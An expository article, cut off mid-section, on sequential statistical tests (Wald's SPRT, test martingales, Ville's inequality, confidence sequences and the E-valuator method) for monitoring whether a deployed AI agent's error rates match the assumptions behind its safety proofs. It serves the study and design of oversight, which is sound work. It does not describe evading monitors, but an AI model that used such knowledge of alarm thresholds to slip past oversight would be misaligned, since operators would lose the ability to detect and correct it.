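# Sequential statistical tests for probabilistic assumptions about learned agents

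## Assumptions about an agent that hold only with some probability

A sequential statistical test examines observations one at a time and, after each one, either reaches a decision or waits for more. Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University developed such tests during the Second World War to make industrial quality control cheaper. Researchers now apply tests derived from these to learned agents, which are programs that choose their own actions and learn their behaviour through training instead of following hand-written rules. A proof that such an agent is safe often relies on assumptions about how often it errs or what it tends to do, and a sequential test can check those assumptions while the agent works.

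Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. Before launch, its engineers prove that wrongly paid refunds will very probably stay within a monthly budget. The proof assumes that the agent fails on at most 1% of tasks and that its mix of actions (looking up an order, paying, refusing, passing the case to a person) stays as it was in testing. It needs the second assumption because only wrong payments count against the budget, so an agent that pays out twice as often can exceed the budget even if its failure rate doesn't rise.

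Behavioural assumptions are statements about how an agent or its environment behaves, on which a proof or a monitor's verdict relies. The proof does not make them true. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that verification always starts from models and assumptions that engineers fix at design time, while nobody can fully anticipate the conditions of deployment. For language models, Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists new kinds of prompts, new users, model updates and people trying to cause harm among the ways these conditions change.

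A monitor is a procedure that reads a run as it unfolds and may raise an alarm or give a verdict at any step. For the refund agent, it would receive one record per task, with the actions taken and a label for success or failure. Somebody has to supply that label, for instance through spot checks. An alarm means that the records would be improbable if the assumption were true, so the proof may no longer apply. The operator then decides how to respond. Xie mentions recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature.

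### Rates, distributions and transition models

The assumption that at most 1% of tasks fail sets an upper bound on a rate, so it still holds if the agent improves. Any shift in the distribution of actions, even a harmless one, breaks the assumption that the mix of actions stays the same. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. An agent that starts passing every awkward request to a person might fail less often even though its mix of actions changes a lot. An agent might also keep exactly the same mix but fail more tasks because it pays the wrong customers.

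Many proofs need a more detailed model, usually a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. For the refund agent, one entry might be a 0.75 probability that a customer sends a receipt when asked. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* that a model learned from finite data almost certainly has its exact numbers wrong, so the operator would learn nothing new from an alarm against those numbers. They instead test a range for each entry, such as 0.7 to 0.8. Some monitors also depend on such a model. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), ProbGuard, which warns when an agent is likely to break a safety rule, uses a Markov chain learned from earlier runs in the same domain. The accuracy of its warnings therefore depends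 on the accuracy of that chain.

### Hypotheses, errors and evidence

To test an assumption, a statistician first states it as a null hypothesis, here "the failure rate is at most 1%", and keeps it until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The alternative hypothesis states one or more specific ways the assumption might be false, for example "the failure rate is 5%". Two errors are possible: rejecting a true null hypothesis (a type I error, which for a monitor is a false alarm) and failing to reject a false one (a type II error, a missed violation). Neither risk can be zero, since even an agent with a 1% failure rate could by bad luck fail ten times in a row.

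The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed data are under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. If tasks are independent and the failure rate is 1% under the null and 5% under the alternative, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.01 = 5 and each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. One failure in a hundred tasks gives a ratio of about 0.08, so that result is about twelve times more probable at a 1% failure rate than at 5%. Five failures in a hundred tasks give a ratio of about 62.

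Because the ratio is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and one can ask how much each task adds on average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per observation when the alternative is true. For an alternative rate q and a null rate p it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which for 5% against 1% comes to about 0.041 per task. The larger this number, the fewer tasks it takes to tell the two apart.

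### What goes wrong when a monitor keeps testing

The statistical test most people know fixes the sample size in advance. The engineers examine, say, 1,000 tasks, count the failures, and reject the null hypothesis if the probability of at least that many failures under it is at most 5%. A single test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

A monitor can't wait until task 1,000 to raise an alarm, but if it runs the same 5% test after every task and raises an alarm at the first rejection, its chance of a false alarm can rise well above 5%. Each test has an error rate of at most 5%, but every additional test is another opportunity for a false alarm. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson, a medical statistician, showed that testing accumulating trial data ten times raises a nominal 5% error rate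 to nearly 20%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated surveys in which respondents chose at random, so there was no effect to find. By the time 2,500 people had answered, a 5% test checked continuously had falsely detected an effect in about 35% of the simulations.

If the monitor runs for ever, the false alarm becomes certain. Suppose the agent fails on exactly 1% of tasks, and measure its excess failures after n tasks in standard deviations:

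Z(n) = (failures − 0.01n) / √(0.0099n).

For large n, the 5% test rejects when Z(n) exceeds about 1.645, whatever n is. By the law of the iterated logarithm, Z(n) comes within any chosen percentage of √(2 ln ln n) infinitely often, with probability one. Since that expression grows without limit, Z(n) must eventually exceed 1.645. If the agent fails on strictly fewer than 1% of tasks, Z(n) drifts away from the threshold and may never cross it. Statisticians have known about the problem since at least the 1940s, and Anscombe named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

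The practical importance of this is open to argument. The value of √(2 ln ln n) rises only from about 1.97 at a thousand tasks to 2.46 at a billion. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who remarked on this "fabulous slowness" and called the objection theoretical rather than practical. He had a point about the certainty of eventually rejecting a true assumption, but the false-alarm rate is already inflated fourfold after McPherson's ten looks, and a monitor that checks every task for months looks far more often than that.

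One fix is to use a stricter significance threshold at each look. In McPherson's scenario, testing at 1.07% instead of 5% brings the overall error over ten looks back to 5%. This works for a clinical trial, where the protocol can state the number of looks beforehand, but it suits a monitor badly because nobody knows how many tasks the agent will do. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, found the same problem at companies running experiments on their websites, where users watched the results continuously despite textbook advice against it. They concluded that it was reasonable for users to want to do this, and that the statistical methods should change to allow it.

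### Evidence as winnings

The remedy is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often one checks it. It is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each task, she stakes all her money and names a payoff for every possible outcome. She may choose any payoffs whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 per unit staked.

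To bet against "at most 1%", she could ask for a payoff of 5 on a failure and about 0.96 (exactly 0.95/0.99) on a success. At a failure rate of 1% the expected payoff is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, and at any lower rate it is less, so the bet satisfies the rule for every rate that the null hypothesis allows. Her wealth W(t) after t tasks is the product of the payoffs so far, which here equals the likelihood ratio of a 5% failure rate to a 1% rate. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) show in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that, in a test of one distribution against another, the likelihood ratio is the bet whose wealth grows fastest on a logarithmic scale when the alternative is true.

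Such a wealth process is a test martingale, which means that it is non-negative, starts at 1, and cannot grow on average under the null hypothesis. The expected value of W(t), given everything up to task t − 1, is then at most W(t − 1). *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) and most of the literature use "martingale" only when expected wealth stays the same, and "supermartingale" when it may fall. The difference rarely matters for a monitor, so "martingale" can be used for both.

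The monitor raises an alarm when the gambler has become rich enough. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved how unlikely that is if the null hypothesis is true:

P(W(t) ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the threshold 1/α is 20. For the proof, suppose the gambler stops betting and keeps her money at τ, the first task at which her wealth reaches 1/α. Stopping early doesn't give her an edge, so her expected wealth at any horizon n is still at most 1. She holds at least 1/α if she has stopped by then, and at least zero otherwise, because wealth is never negative. Her expected wealth is therefore at least (1/α) × P(τ ≤ n). Since it is also at most 1, P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α. This is true for every n, so it is true of the whole unbounded run.

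The proof requires the gambler's wealth to stay non-negative, so she can stake only what she has. If she could borrow, she could double her stake after each loss until she won, and would almost surely come out ahead.

The inequality is usually a little loose because wealth can jump well past the threshold. For example, one more failure takes a gambler from 19 units to 95. The real chance of a false alarm is therefore somewhat below α. Ramdas and colleagues regard this as a second-order effect, but bets that pay 5 to 1 on a rare event must overshoot more than most.

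Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee that the gambler wins when the assumption is false. Whether she does depends heavily on her choice of bet. Suppose the refund agent really fails on 5% of tasks. Log-wealth then grows by about 0.041 per task, and wealth reaches 20 after roughly 73 tasks. Now suppose it fails on 2%, which also violates the assumption. Although the expected payoff of the same bet is 1.04, the average logarithm of the payoff is −0.008, so wealth shrinks towards zero over a long run and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. A gambler who bets on 2% instead would need about 770 tasks. If she doesn't know which rate to expect, she can put half a unit on each bet and add up the winnings. The sum is again a test martingale, and at a true rate of 2% it reaches 20 after about 940 tasks, about 170 more than if she had bet only on 2%. Averaging over many bets is called the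 method of mixtures.

When a null hypothesis is so broad that no single game offers a useful bet against it, statisticians use an e-process, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever one stops. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as the smallest wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each distribution in the null hypothesis. Test martingales are the simplest e-processes, and Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes (Ramdas and Wang, 2024, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*).

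### Measuring false alarms and delay

Two common measures describe how often a monitor raises false alarms. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality bounds this probability. The average run length is the expected number of steps to the first alarm when nothing has changed. If the refund agent does 500 tasks a day, a monitor with an average run length of 10,000 tasks will give its first false alarm after 20 days on average.

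A monitor with a false-alarm probability of 5% never raises a false alarm in at least 95% of deployments, so its average run length is infinite. A monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise one, and its chance of a false alarm before a real change approaches one as the change comes later. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) gives this as the reason for controlling the mean time between alarms instead of the false-alarm probability.

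A monitor can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. One that raises an alarm at task 1 with probability one half, and otherwise at task 1,999, has an average run length of 1,000 but is useless. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore also limits the probability of a false alarm by fixed times. The detectors in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) satisfy such a limit. When they are set for an average run length of at least A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/A. With A = 10,000, that is at most 1% over the first hundred tasks.

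Detection delay is the number of steps from the moment an assumption fails to the alarm. It varies from run to run, so researchers report an average over the runs in which the monitor had not already given a false alarm. Some use a more cautious criterion, which Lorden proposed in 1971 and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews. It takes the average delay for the worst possible moment of change and the worst possible history before it.

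In the refund shop example, a long period of good performance delays the gambler's detection of a later rise in failures. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of its first 1,000 tasks and on 5% from then on. Over the first 1,000 tasks, she loses about 0.025 in log-wealth per task, typically leaving her with less than a billionth of a unit. She must win all of that back before she can reach 20, which takes about 670 tasks after the change, instead of the 73 it would take if she started betting at the change.

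She would do better to open a new bet at every step, in case the change happens then. Under a limit on the average run length, Saha and Ramdas can give each bet a full unit. Under a limit on the false-alarm probability, all the bets have to share one unit. A bet opened at step T therefore starts with only a small fraction of that unit, which adds a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of T.

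## Testing a promised failure rate: the sequential probability ratio test

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent promises that it fails on at most 1% of tasks, and the shop would treat a rate of 3% as a clear breach. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, showed how to choose between two such rates as the records come in. In his sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the shop keeps a running sum, starting at zero, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 3% to 1%. Each failure adds ln(0.03/0.01) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099, and each success adds ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ −0.0204. The shop rejects the promise if the sum reaches ln 19 ≈ 2.94, accepts it if the sum falls to −2.94, and otherwise waits for the next task. These thresholds give the shop about a 5% chance of rejecting a true promise and about a 5% chance of accepting the promise when the rate is 3%.

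Three failures in the first 20 tasks bring the sum to 3 × 1.099 − 17 × 0.0204 ≈ 2.95, which is just enough to reject the promise. If the third failure comes at task 21, the sum reaches only 2.93 and the test continues. The test then rejects the promise if a fourth failure comes by task 75 or a fifth comes by task 129. It accepts the promise after 145 tasks without a failure. Each failure postpones acceptance by about 55 tasks, because it takes about that many successes to cancel one failure.

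### Where the thresholds come from

Write A for the upper threshold and B for the lower one, both on the likelihood ratio itself. Any sequence of records that leads to rejection is at least A times as probable at 3% as at 1%. Adding up over all such sequences, the probability of rejecting at 3% is at least A times the probability of rejecting at 1%. If α is the false-alarm probability and β the probability of missing a rate of 3%, this says that 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same argument for the sequences that lead to acceptance gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities and solved for the thresholds:

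A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

With α = β = 5%, A is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and B is 1/19.

The equalities would be exact if the ratio always ended on a threshold. A success changes the ratio by only 2%, so it barely overshoots the lower threshold, but a failure triples it and usually takes it well past the upper threshold of 19. In this example, the actual false-alarm probability is therefore about 3.5%, while the risk of missing a 3% rate stays at about 5%. In other cases, one of the two error probabilities can be slightly above its target, but their sum never exceeds α + β.

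### How long the test takes

Wald derived the test's expected length from an identity. If each task adds the same amount to the sum on average, the expected sum when the test stops equals that amount times the expected number of tasks.

At a failure rate of 3%, the average task adds 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0132 to the log-likelihood ratio, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of 3% from 1%. The test stops near +2.94 in 95% of runs and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final value is about 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0132 gives an expected length of about 200 tasks. At a failure rate of 1%, the average task subtracts 0.0092, and the expected length is 2.65/0.0092, or about 290 tasks. These estimates ignore overshoot. Including it raises the first to about 230 tasks and barely changes the second.

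A fixed-sample test with the same two error probabilities needs about 490 tasks, whichever rate is true. The SPRT needs 40% to 60% fewer tasks on average. Individual runs vary widely in length, and some exceed 490 tasks because the test has no maximum length.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the SPRT has the smallest expected length, under both the null hypothesis and the alternative, among tests with finite expected length whose two error probabilities are no larger than the SPRT's. One can see why by imagining a Bayesian who pays a fixed price for each record and a penalty for a wrong decision. The likelihood ratio contains all the information the records give about the two hypotheses, and another record is worth buying only while that ratio leaves her undecided. Her best policy is therefore to stop when the ratio leaves some interval, as the SPRT does.

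The theorem requires two fully specified hypotheses and independent observations drawn from one of them. It doesn't apply if the operator knows the promised rate but has no particular alternative in mind, or if the agent handles related tasks in a row.

The saving matters most when each trial costs money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of one complex run of an agent built on a frontier model at $5 to $15. It uses the SPRT to check whether an agent still passes its tests after its prompt or model changes. In one example, which tests a pass rate of 90% against 80% with error probabilities of 5% and 10%, an agent that passes every trial clears the test after 20. The paper reports that the SPRT reduced the number of trials by 78% in each of three scenarios.

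### Rates between 1% and 3%

The real rate may be neither 1% nor 3%. For any rate p, one can find the number h, other than zero, for which

p × 3^h + (1 − p) × (0.97/0.99)^h = 1.

The likelihood ratio raised to the power h then stays the same on average from task to task. Its expected value when the test stops is therefore still 1, so the test rejects with probability about 1/(1 + 19^h). At p = 1%, h = 1 and this probability is 5%, as designed. At p = 3%, h = −1 and it is 95%.

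| Real failure rate | Chance that the test rejects the promise | Expected number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 200 |
| 1% | 5% | 290 |
| 1.5% | 27% | 380 |
| 1.82% | 50% | 390 |
| 2% | 62% | 370 |
| 2.5% | 86% | 280 |
| 3% | 95% | 200 |

These are all first-order approximations. The chance of rejection rises with the failure rate, so the error probabilities of a test designed for 1% and 3% are no higher at rates below 1% or above 3%. These bounds don't apply between 1% and 3%. For example, an agent that fails on 2% of tasks exceeds the promised rate, but the test accepts it 38% of the time.

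The test is slowest at a failure rate of 1.82%, where the effects of successes and failures on the sum cancel out on average. Its expected length there is still below 490 tasks, but this depends on the error probabilities. If each is 0.1%, the SPRT takes about 2,130 tasks on average at that rate, compared with 1,740 for the fixed-sample test. This doesn't contradict Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem, which covers only the two rates in the hypotheses.

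The shop can narrow the gap by testing 1% against 2%, but the test then needs about 680 tasks if the rate is 2% and 850 if it is 1%. Quality engineers call the gap the indifference region because they assume the buyer would accept either decision if the rate falls there. Younes and Simmons brought the idea to computer science in 2002, in what became known as statistical model checking. Their method simulates a probabilistic model repeatedly, checks whether each run has some property, and uses the SPRT to decide whether the property's probability is above a required bound. Grunske and Zhang (2009) used sequential tests to check such probabilistic properties on running systems.

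### When the alternative is unknown

A shop that wants to keep monitoring an agent gains little from accepting it, since an agent that passed in March may fail in April. The shop can drop the lower threshold and raise the upper one from 19 to 20, the value that Ville's inequality requires to keep the false-alarm probability at or below 5%. This gives the gambler's test, with all her money bet on a failure rate of 3%.

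If the agent fails on 2% of tasks, a bet on 3% takes about 1,500 tasks to reach 20, twice as many as a bet on 2%. One remedy is the method of mixtures. Suppose the gambler splits her unit equally among bets on 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Her total is always at least a fifth of what she would have had with everything on the best of the five, so it is sure to reach 20 and raise an alarm by the time that bet has multiplied its stake by 100. The extra factor of five adds at most about 120 tasks if the true rate is 3%, but at 2% the mixture takes more than 300 fewer tasks than betting on 3% alone. She could also spread the stake continuously over all rates above 1%. Her log-wealth would then trail that of the best single bet by an amount that grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of tasks.

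Every rate in the mixture has to be above 1%. A bet on 0.5% would pay out on successes, so it would make money against an agent that failed less often than promised, and the shop would get a false alarm.

The other remedy is to learn the rate during the run. Let z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Before task t, the gambler chooses a number λ between 0 and 100, using only earlier tasks, and her wealth is multiplied by

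1 + λ(z − 0.01).

The upper limit keeps her wealth from going negative. Betting on a failure rate q means setting λ = (q − 0.01)/(0.01 × 0.99), which is about 2.02 for q = 3%. An adaptive gambler can use her current estimate of the failure rate as q, and bet nothing while that estimate is at or below 1%.

The formula also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the overpaid share of a refund. For these losses, *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation from the betting literature. With a promised limit ε, it sets λ to (m − ε)/(v + (m − ε)²), where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses so far, and keeps the result between 0 and 1/(2ε). The approximation is good when the real rate is only slightly above the limit. When the real rate is 3% and the limit is 1%, it gives a λ of about 0.68, a third of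 the best value, and the alarm takes about 340 tasks instead of 230. For plain success or failure, the exact formula is just as easy to use.

### When tasks depend on one another

Consecutive tasks are rarely independent. One customer may write five times about the same parcel, and a broken payment system makes every refund fail until someone fixes it. Calculations of the SPRT's expected length assume independence, but the test controls false alarms without that assumption.

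Let p(t) be the probability that task t fails, given everything that happened before it. The expected factor by which the gambler's wealth changes on that task is 1 + λ(p(t) − 0.01). If p(t) is at most 1%, this factor is at most 1, whatever λ she picked. Her wealth is then a test martingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds even if p(t) depends on the past or changes from task to task, as long as it stays at or below 1%. Timans and colleagues use the same null hypothesis, that the expected loss at every step, given the past, is at most ε.

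A long-run failure rate of 1% isn't enough to keep the chance of an alarm below the nominal 5%. Suppose failures always come in pairs, because the customer repeats the request and the agent makes the same mistake again. The agent can still fail on only 1% of tasks in the long run, but the first failure in a pair makes the second certain. Each pair multiplies a bet on 3% by nine, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 rises to about 15%. Whether this alarm is false depends on what the proof assumes. If the proof needs only the long-run rate, the alarm is false. If the proof treats failures as independent, for instance to bound the chance of a very expensive day, the alarm reveals a real fault in the proof.

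Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on image classifiers, with ε and the permitted false-alarm probability both set to 10%. In one experiment, the classifier had to flag pictures unlike its training data, and the share of such pictures rose in steps. An alarm based on the running average of the errors often came too early, while the betting monitors met their guarantee but took longer. In another experiment, on satellite images, the classifier was trained on the first 11 years of data and monitored over the last five. The product form of the bet had the shortest delays of the methods that control false alarms. The researchers also tried a sliding window that ignores old observations, so that a long good period wouldn't delay the alarm, but they warn that this raises the chance of a false alarm.

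### Comparing the agent with its own past

Sometimes nobody has promised a number, and the operator only wants the agent to do about as well as it did in testing. The failure rate in testing is itself an estimate, so both sides of the comparison are uncertain. This is the problem that Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, set out to solve. Their null hypothesis is

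deployment risk ≤ test risk + tolerance,

where risk means the expected value of some bounded loss, such as the failure rate, and the tolerance is an increase the operator is willing to ignore. They wanted a monitor that ignores harmless changes in the data, such as a rise in requests about shoes when the agent handles shoes as well as anything else.

They ruled out the SPRT because it requires known distributions, which the operator doesn't have for a general loss, and used confidence sequences instead. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is right with probability 95% at one sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives a new bound after every observation, and with probability 95% all of the bounds are right.

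One way to build a lower bound on the failure rate is to run many bets at once. For every candidate rate m, a gambler bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most m. After each task, the lower bound is the smallest m whose gambler has not yet reached 20. The bound can be wrong only if the gambler betting against the true rate has reached 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance that she ever does is at most 5%. Suppose each gambler bets that the rate is three times her m. After 10 failures in 200 tasks, an observed rate of 5%, every gambler with m below about 2.0% has reached 20. The shop can then be confident that the true rate is at least about 2.0%.

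Podkopaev and Ramdas compute such a lower bound for the deployment risk and an ordinary upper bound for the test risk. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the null hypothesis is true, this can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so the false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the bounds' error probabilities. They usually set each error probability to δ/2, which limits the false-alarm probability to δ.

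When failures are rare, a loose upper bound on the test failure rate can make the monitor miss real increases. Suppose the agent failed on 10 of 1,000 tasks in testing. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, puts the test rate at no more than 5.3% with 97.5% confidence, while the exact binomial bound is 1.8%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the shop could expect an alarm only for rates above 2.8% using the binomial bound, or above 6.3% using Hoeffding. More deployment data doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found in simulations that monitors detected harmful shifts sooner when their bounds accounted for the variance of the losses.

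They tested the method on two sets of deliberately corrupted images. In the first experiment, a small neural network had been trained on clean handwritten digits, and the monitor tested for a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate. They ran the test 50 times for each corruption, using batches of 50 images. Only shifting the digits within the frame consistently harmed the network's performance, although it is arguably the mildest of the corruptions to a human eye. The second experiment used a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, designed to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. The researchers added fog to the images at three levels of severity and set a tolerance of five percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

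They also tried correcting an ordinary confidence bound for repeated looks by dividing its allowed error probability among them, giving look i a share proportional to 1/i². The corrected bound was looser than the betting bound at every sample size they considered.

If the data drift instead of changing once, their null hypothesis concerns the running risk, which is the average of the expected losses since deployment and reacts slowly. For example, an agent might have a 1% failure rate in testing and a tolerance of one percentage point. If it fails on 1% of its first 1,000 tasks after deployment and on 3% after that, its running risk doesn't exceed 2% until after task 2,000, so the null hypothesis is true until then. With a limit of 2%, the null hypothesis of Timans and colleagues would be false from task 1,001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas,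 2023) adapts the approach to a sudden change, with an expected detection delay that shrinks as the rise in risk gets larger.

### When nobody sees the failures

All of these methods require a record of which tasks failed, but the shop may learn of a wrong refund months later or never. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with the output of a second model, trained on labelled data to predict the first model's errors.

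Amoukou and colleagues use the second model's predictions only to flag the cases most likely to have a large error, because the model is often inaccurate and averaging its predicted errors works badly. They choose the cut-offs on a labelled calibration set, so as to flag as many of the large errors as possible while keeping at most about 20% of the flags wrong. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases and subtracts the share of wrong flags found in calibration.

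Suppose that in calibration the second model correctly flags 0.8% of the refund agent's tasks as failures and wrongly flags another 0.2%, for a total of 1%. Later it flags 2.5%. If it still wrongly flags 0.2% of tasks, at least 2.3% are now failing. The monitor puts confidence bounds around these quantities and compares them as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

The guarantee relies on an assumption about the error predictor. The share of tasks that are flagged but fine, averaged over the deployment so far, must never rise above its original level. A new product line could break this assumption by bringing in long, unusual complaints that the error predictor flags but the agent handles well. Without labels, the operator can't check whether this has happened. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their experiments.

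On about 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the flagging method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The averaging method detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. The methods were then tested on real shifts in US census data, where models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted incomes in other states and later years. The flagging method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 1.9% of its alarms false, and its alarms came on average about 430 observations after the shift. The averaging method detected 1%. Because even the better method missed about half of the harmful shifts in the census data, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the agent is doing well.

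A small number of true labels removes the need for the assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from another model, such as a language model acting as judge. Suppose the judge marks 4% of the refund agent's unchecked tasks as failures. On the tasks people checked, it marks 3.5% as failures when only 1% failed, so it overstates the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 4% − 2.5% = 1.5%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the checked tasks measure the judge's bias under current conditions. The false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the judge. A bad judge only makes the estimate noisier, and the method gives the judge's labels less weight when they have helped little in past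 data.

Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%. On images with slowly increasing noise, the running risk passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the true labels, raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm in the period they studied. In a second test, a small language model answered exam questions that became harder from step 200. Its running risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the unlabelled cases and 530 without them. The quality of the judge made a larger difference. Among the five judges compared, the average alarm time fell from 509 steps with the weakest to 450 with GPT-4.1.

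## Stopping agent runs that are likely to fail: E-valuator

A test of an agent's failure rate uses only finished tasks, so it can't help with the task in progress. An agent that makes a mistake at its second action may take twenty more, and the shop pays for all of them. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing inside a single run. After each action, it compares the run so far with earlier runs that succeeded and others that failed. It raises an alarm once the run looks enough like the failures, and the operator can then stop the run, restart it or pass the case to a person.

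The comparison uses scores from a verifier, a second model that rates the run after every action. The verifier can be a language model asked for the probability of success, or a process reward model trained to judge individual steps of reasoning. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false alarm occurs when the monitor flags a run that would have succeeded. Power is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags.

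The false-alarm probability is thus the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, which can differ greatly from the share of alarms that are false. On routine refunds, where the agent fails on 1% of tasks, a false-alarm probability of 10% allows up to 990 false alarms in 10,000 tasks, and there are only 100 failures to catch. The method makes more sense for tasks on which the agent often fails. Suppose the agent also handles disputed refunds and succeeds on only 80% of them.

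### A likelihood ratio learned from past runs

Write S(1), …, S(t) for the verifier's scores after the first t actions. The test statistic is the density ratio

M(t) = p(S(1), …, S(t) | failure) / p(S(1), …, S(t) | success).

If the shop knew both distributions, M(t) would be the likelihood ratio of Wald's test, and by Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when M(t) ≥ 1/α would have false-alarm probability at most α. The scores needn't be independent, because the formula uses the probability of the whole sequence.

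In practice nobody knows the two distributions. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio with a classifier, using Bayes' rule. If g is the probability of success given the scores so far, and π is the overall share of successful runs, then

M(t) = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

For example, suppose the classifier estimates a 40% chance of success after the third action of a disputed refund. Then M(3) = (0.6/0.4) × (0.8/0.2) = 6. The odds of failure were 1 to 4 before the run and are now 3 to 2, which is six times as high.

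E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step, usually a logistic regression, because the number of scores grows with each step. It trains the classifier for step t only on runs that lasted at least t steps. If failing runs tend to be longer, reaching step t is evidence of failure, and the estimated ratio includes that evidence.

### Why an estimated ratio breaks Ville's guarantee

An estimated ratio can have an expected value above 1 under the null hypothesis, and Ville's inequality then no longer applies. Suppose the verifier gives only two scores, low and high, and the probability of a low score is 10% at each step of a successful run and 50% at each step of a failing one. The true ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a low score and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a high one, and its expected value at each step of a successful run is exactly 1.

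Now suppose that, by chance, only 5% of the scores in the successful calibration runs were low. The estimated payoffs are then 0.5/0.05 = 10 and 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The expected payoff in a successful run becomes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.53 ≈ 1.47, so the gambler's expected wealth grows even in runs that will succeed. If the scores are independent and the run is long, her chance of ever reaching 20 is more than 10%, twice the 5% that Ville's inequality would allow. Using a separate classifier at each step adds another problem, because the estimates at successive steps may be inconsistent.

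The violation also occurs in practice. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used an estimated ratio with the threshold 1/α to monitor a small language model solving mathematics problems. The false-alarm rate exceeded α when α was 5% and when it was 10%.

One might try to repair the ratio by dividing it by its average over a sample of successful runs. Forré and Brenner (2026), in *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing*, explain why this fails: the expected value of a quotient generally differs from the quotient of the expected values. Their solution is to include the new observation in the average. If h is any non-negative score, z the new observation and z₁, …, z_K observations known to come from the null hypothesis, they use

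E = (K + 1) h(z) / (h(z) + h(z₁) + … + h(z_K)).

Under the null hypothesis all K + 1 observations are alike, so each one's expected share of the total is 1/(K + 1). The expected value of E is therefore 1, however bad h is. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) uses the same idea to decide when a system that keeps proposing candidates, such as protein designs, can accept one.

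This makes a single comparison valid, but an agent's run produces many comparisons, and these are far from independent because the verifier scores from successive actions concern the same run. Forré and Brenner multiply their values over time only for independent observations, and Hegazy and colleagues treat each proposal as a separate hypothesis.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Sadhuka and colleagues keep the estimated ratio but replace the threshold. A successful run causes a false alarm exactly when its largest value of M(t) exceeds the threshold. To set the threshold, they therefore only need to know how those maxima are distributed, and past successful runs provide a sample.

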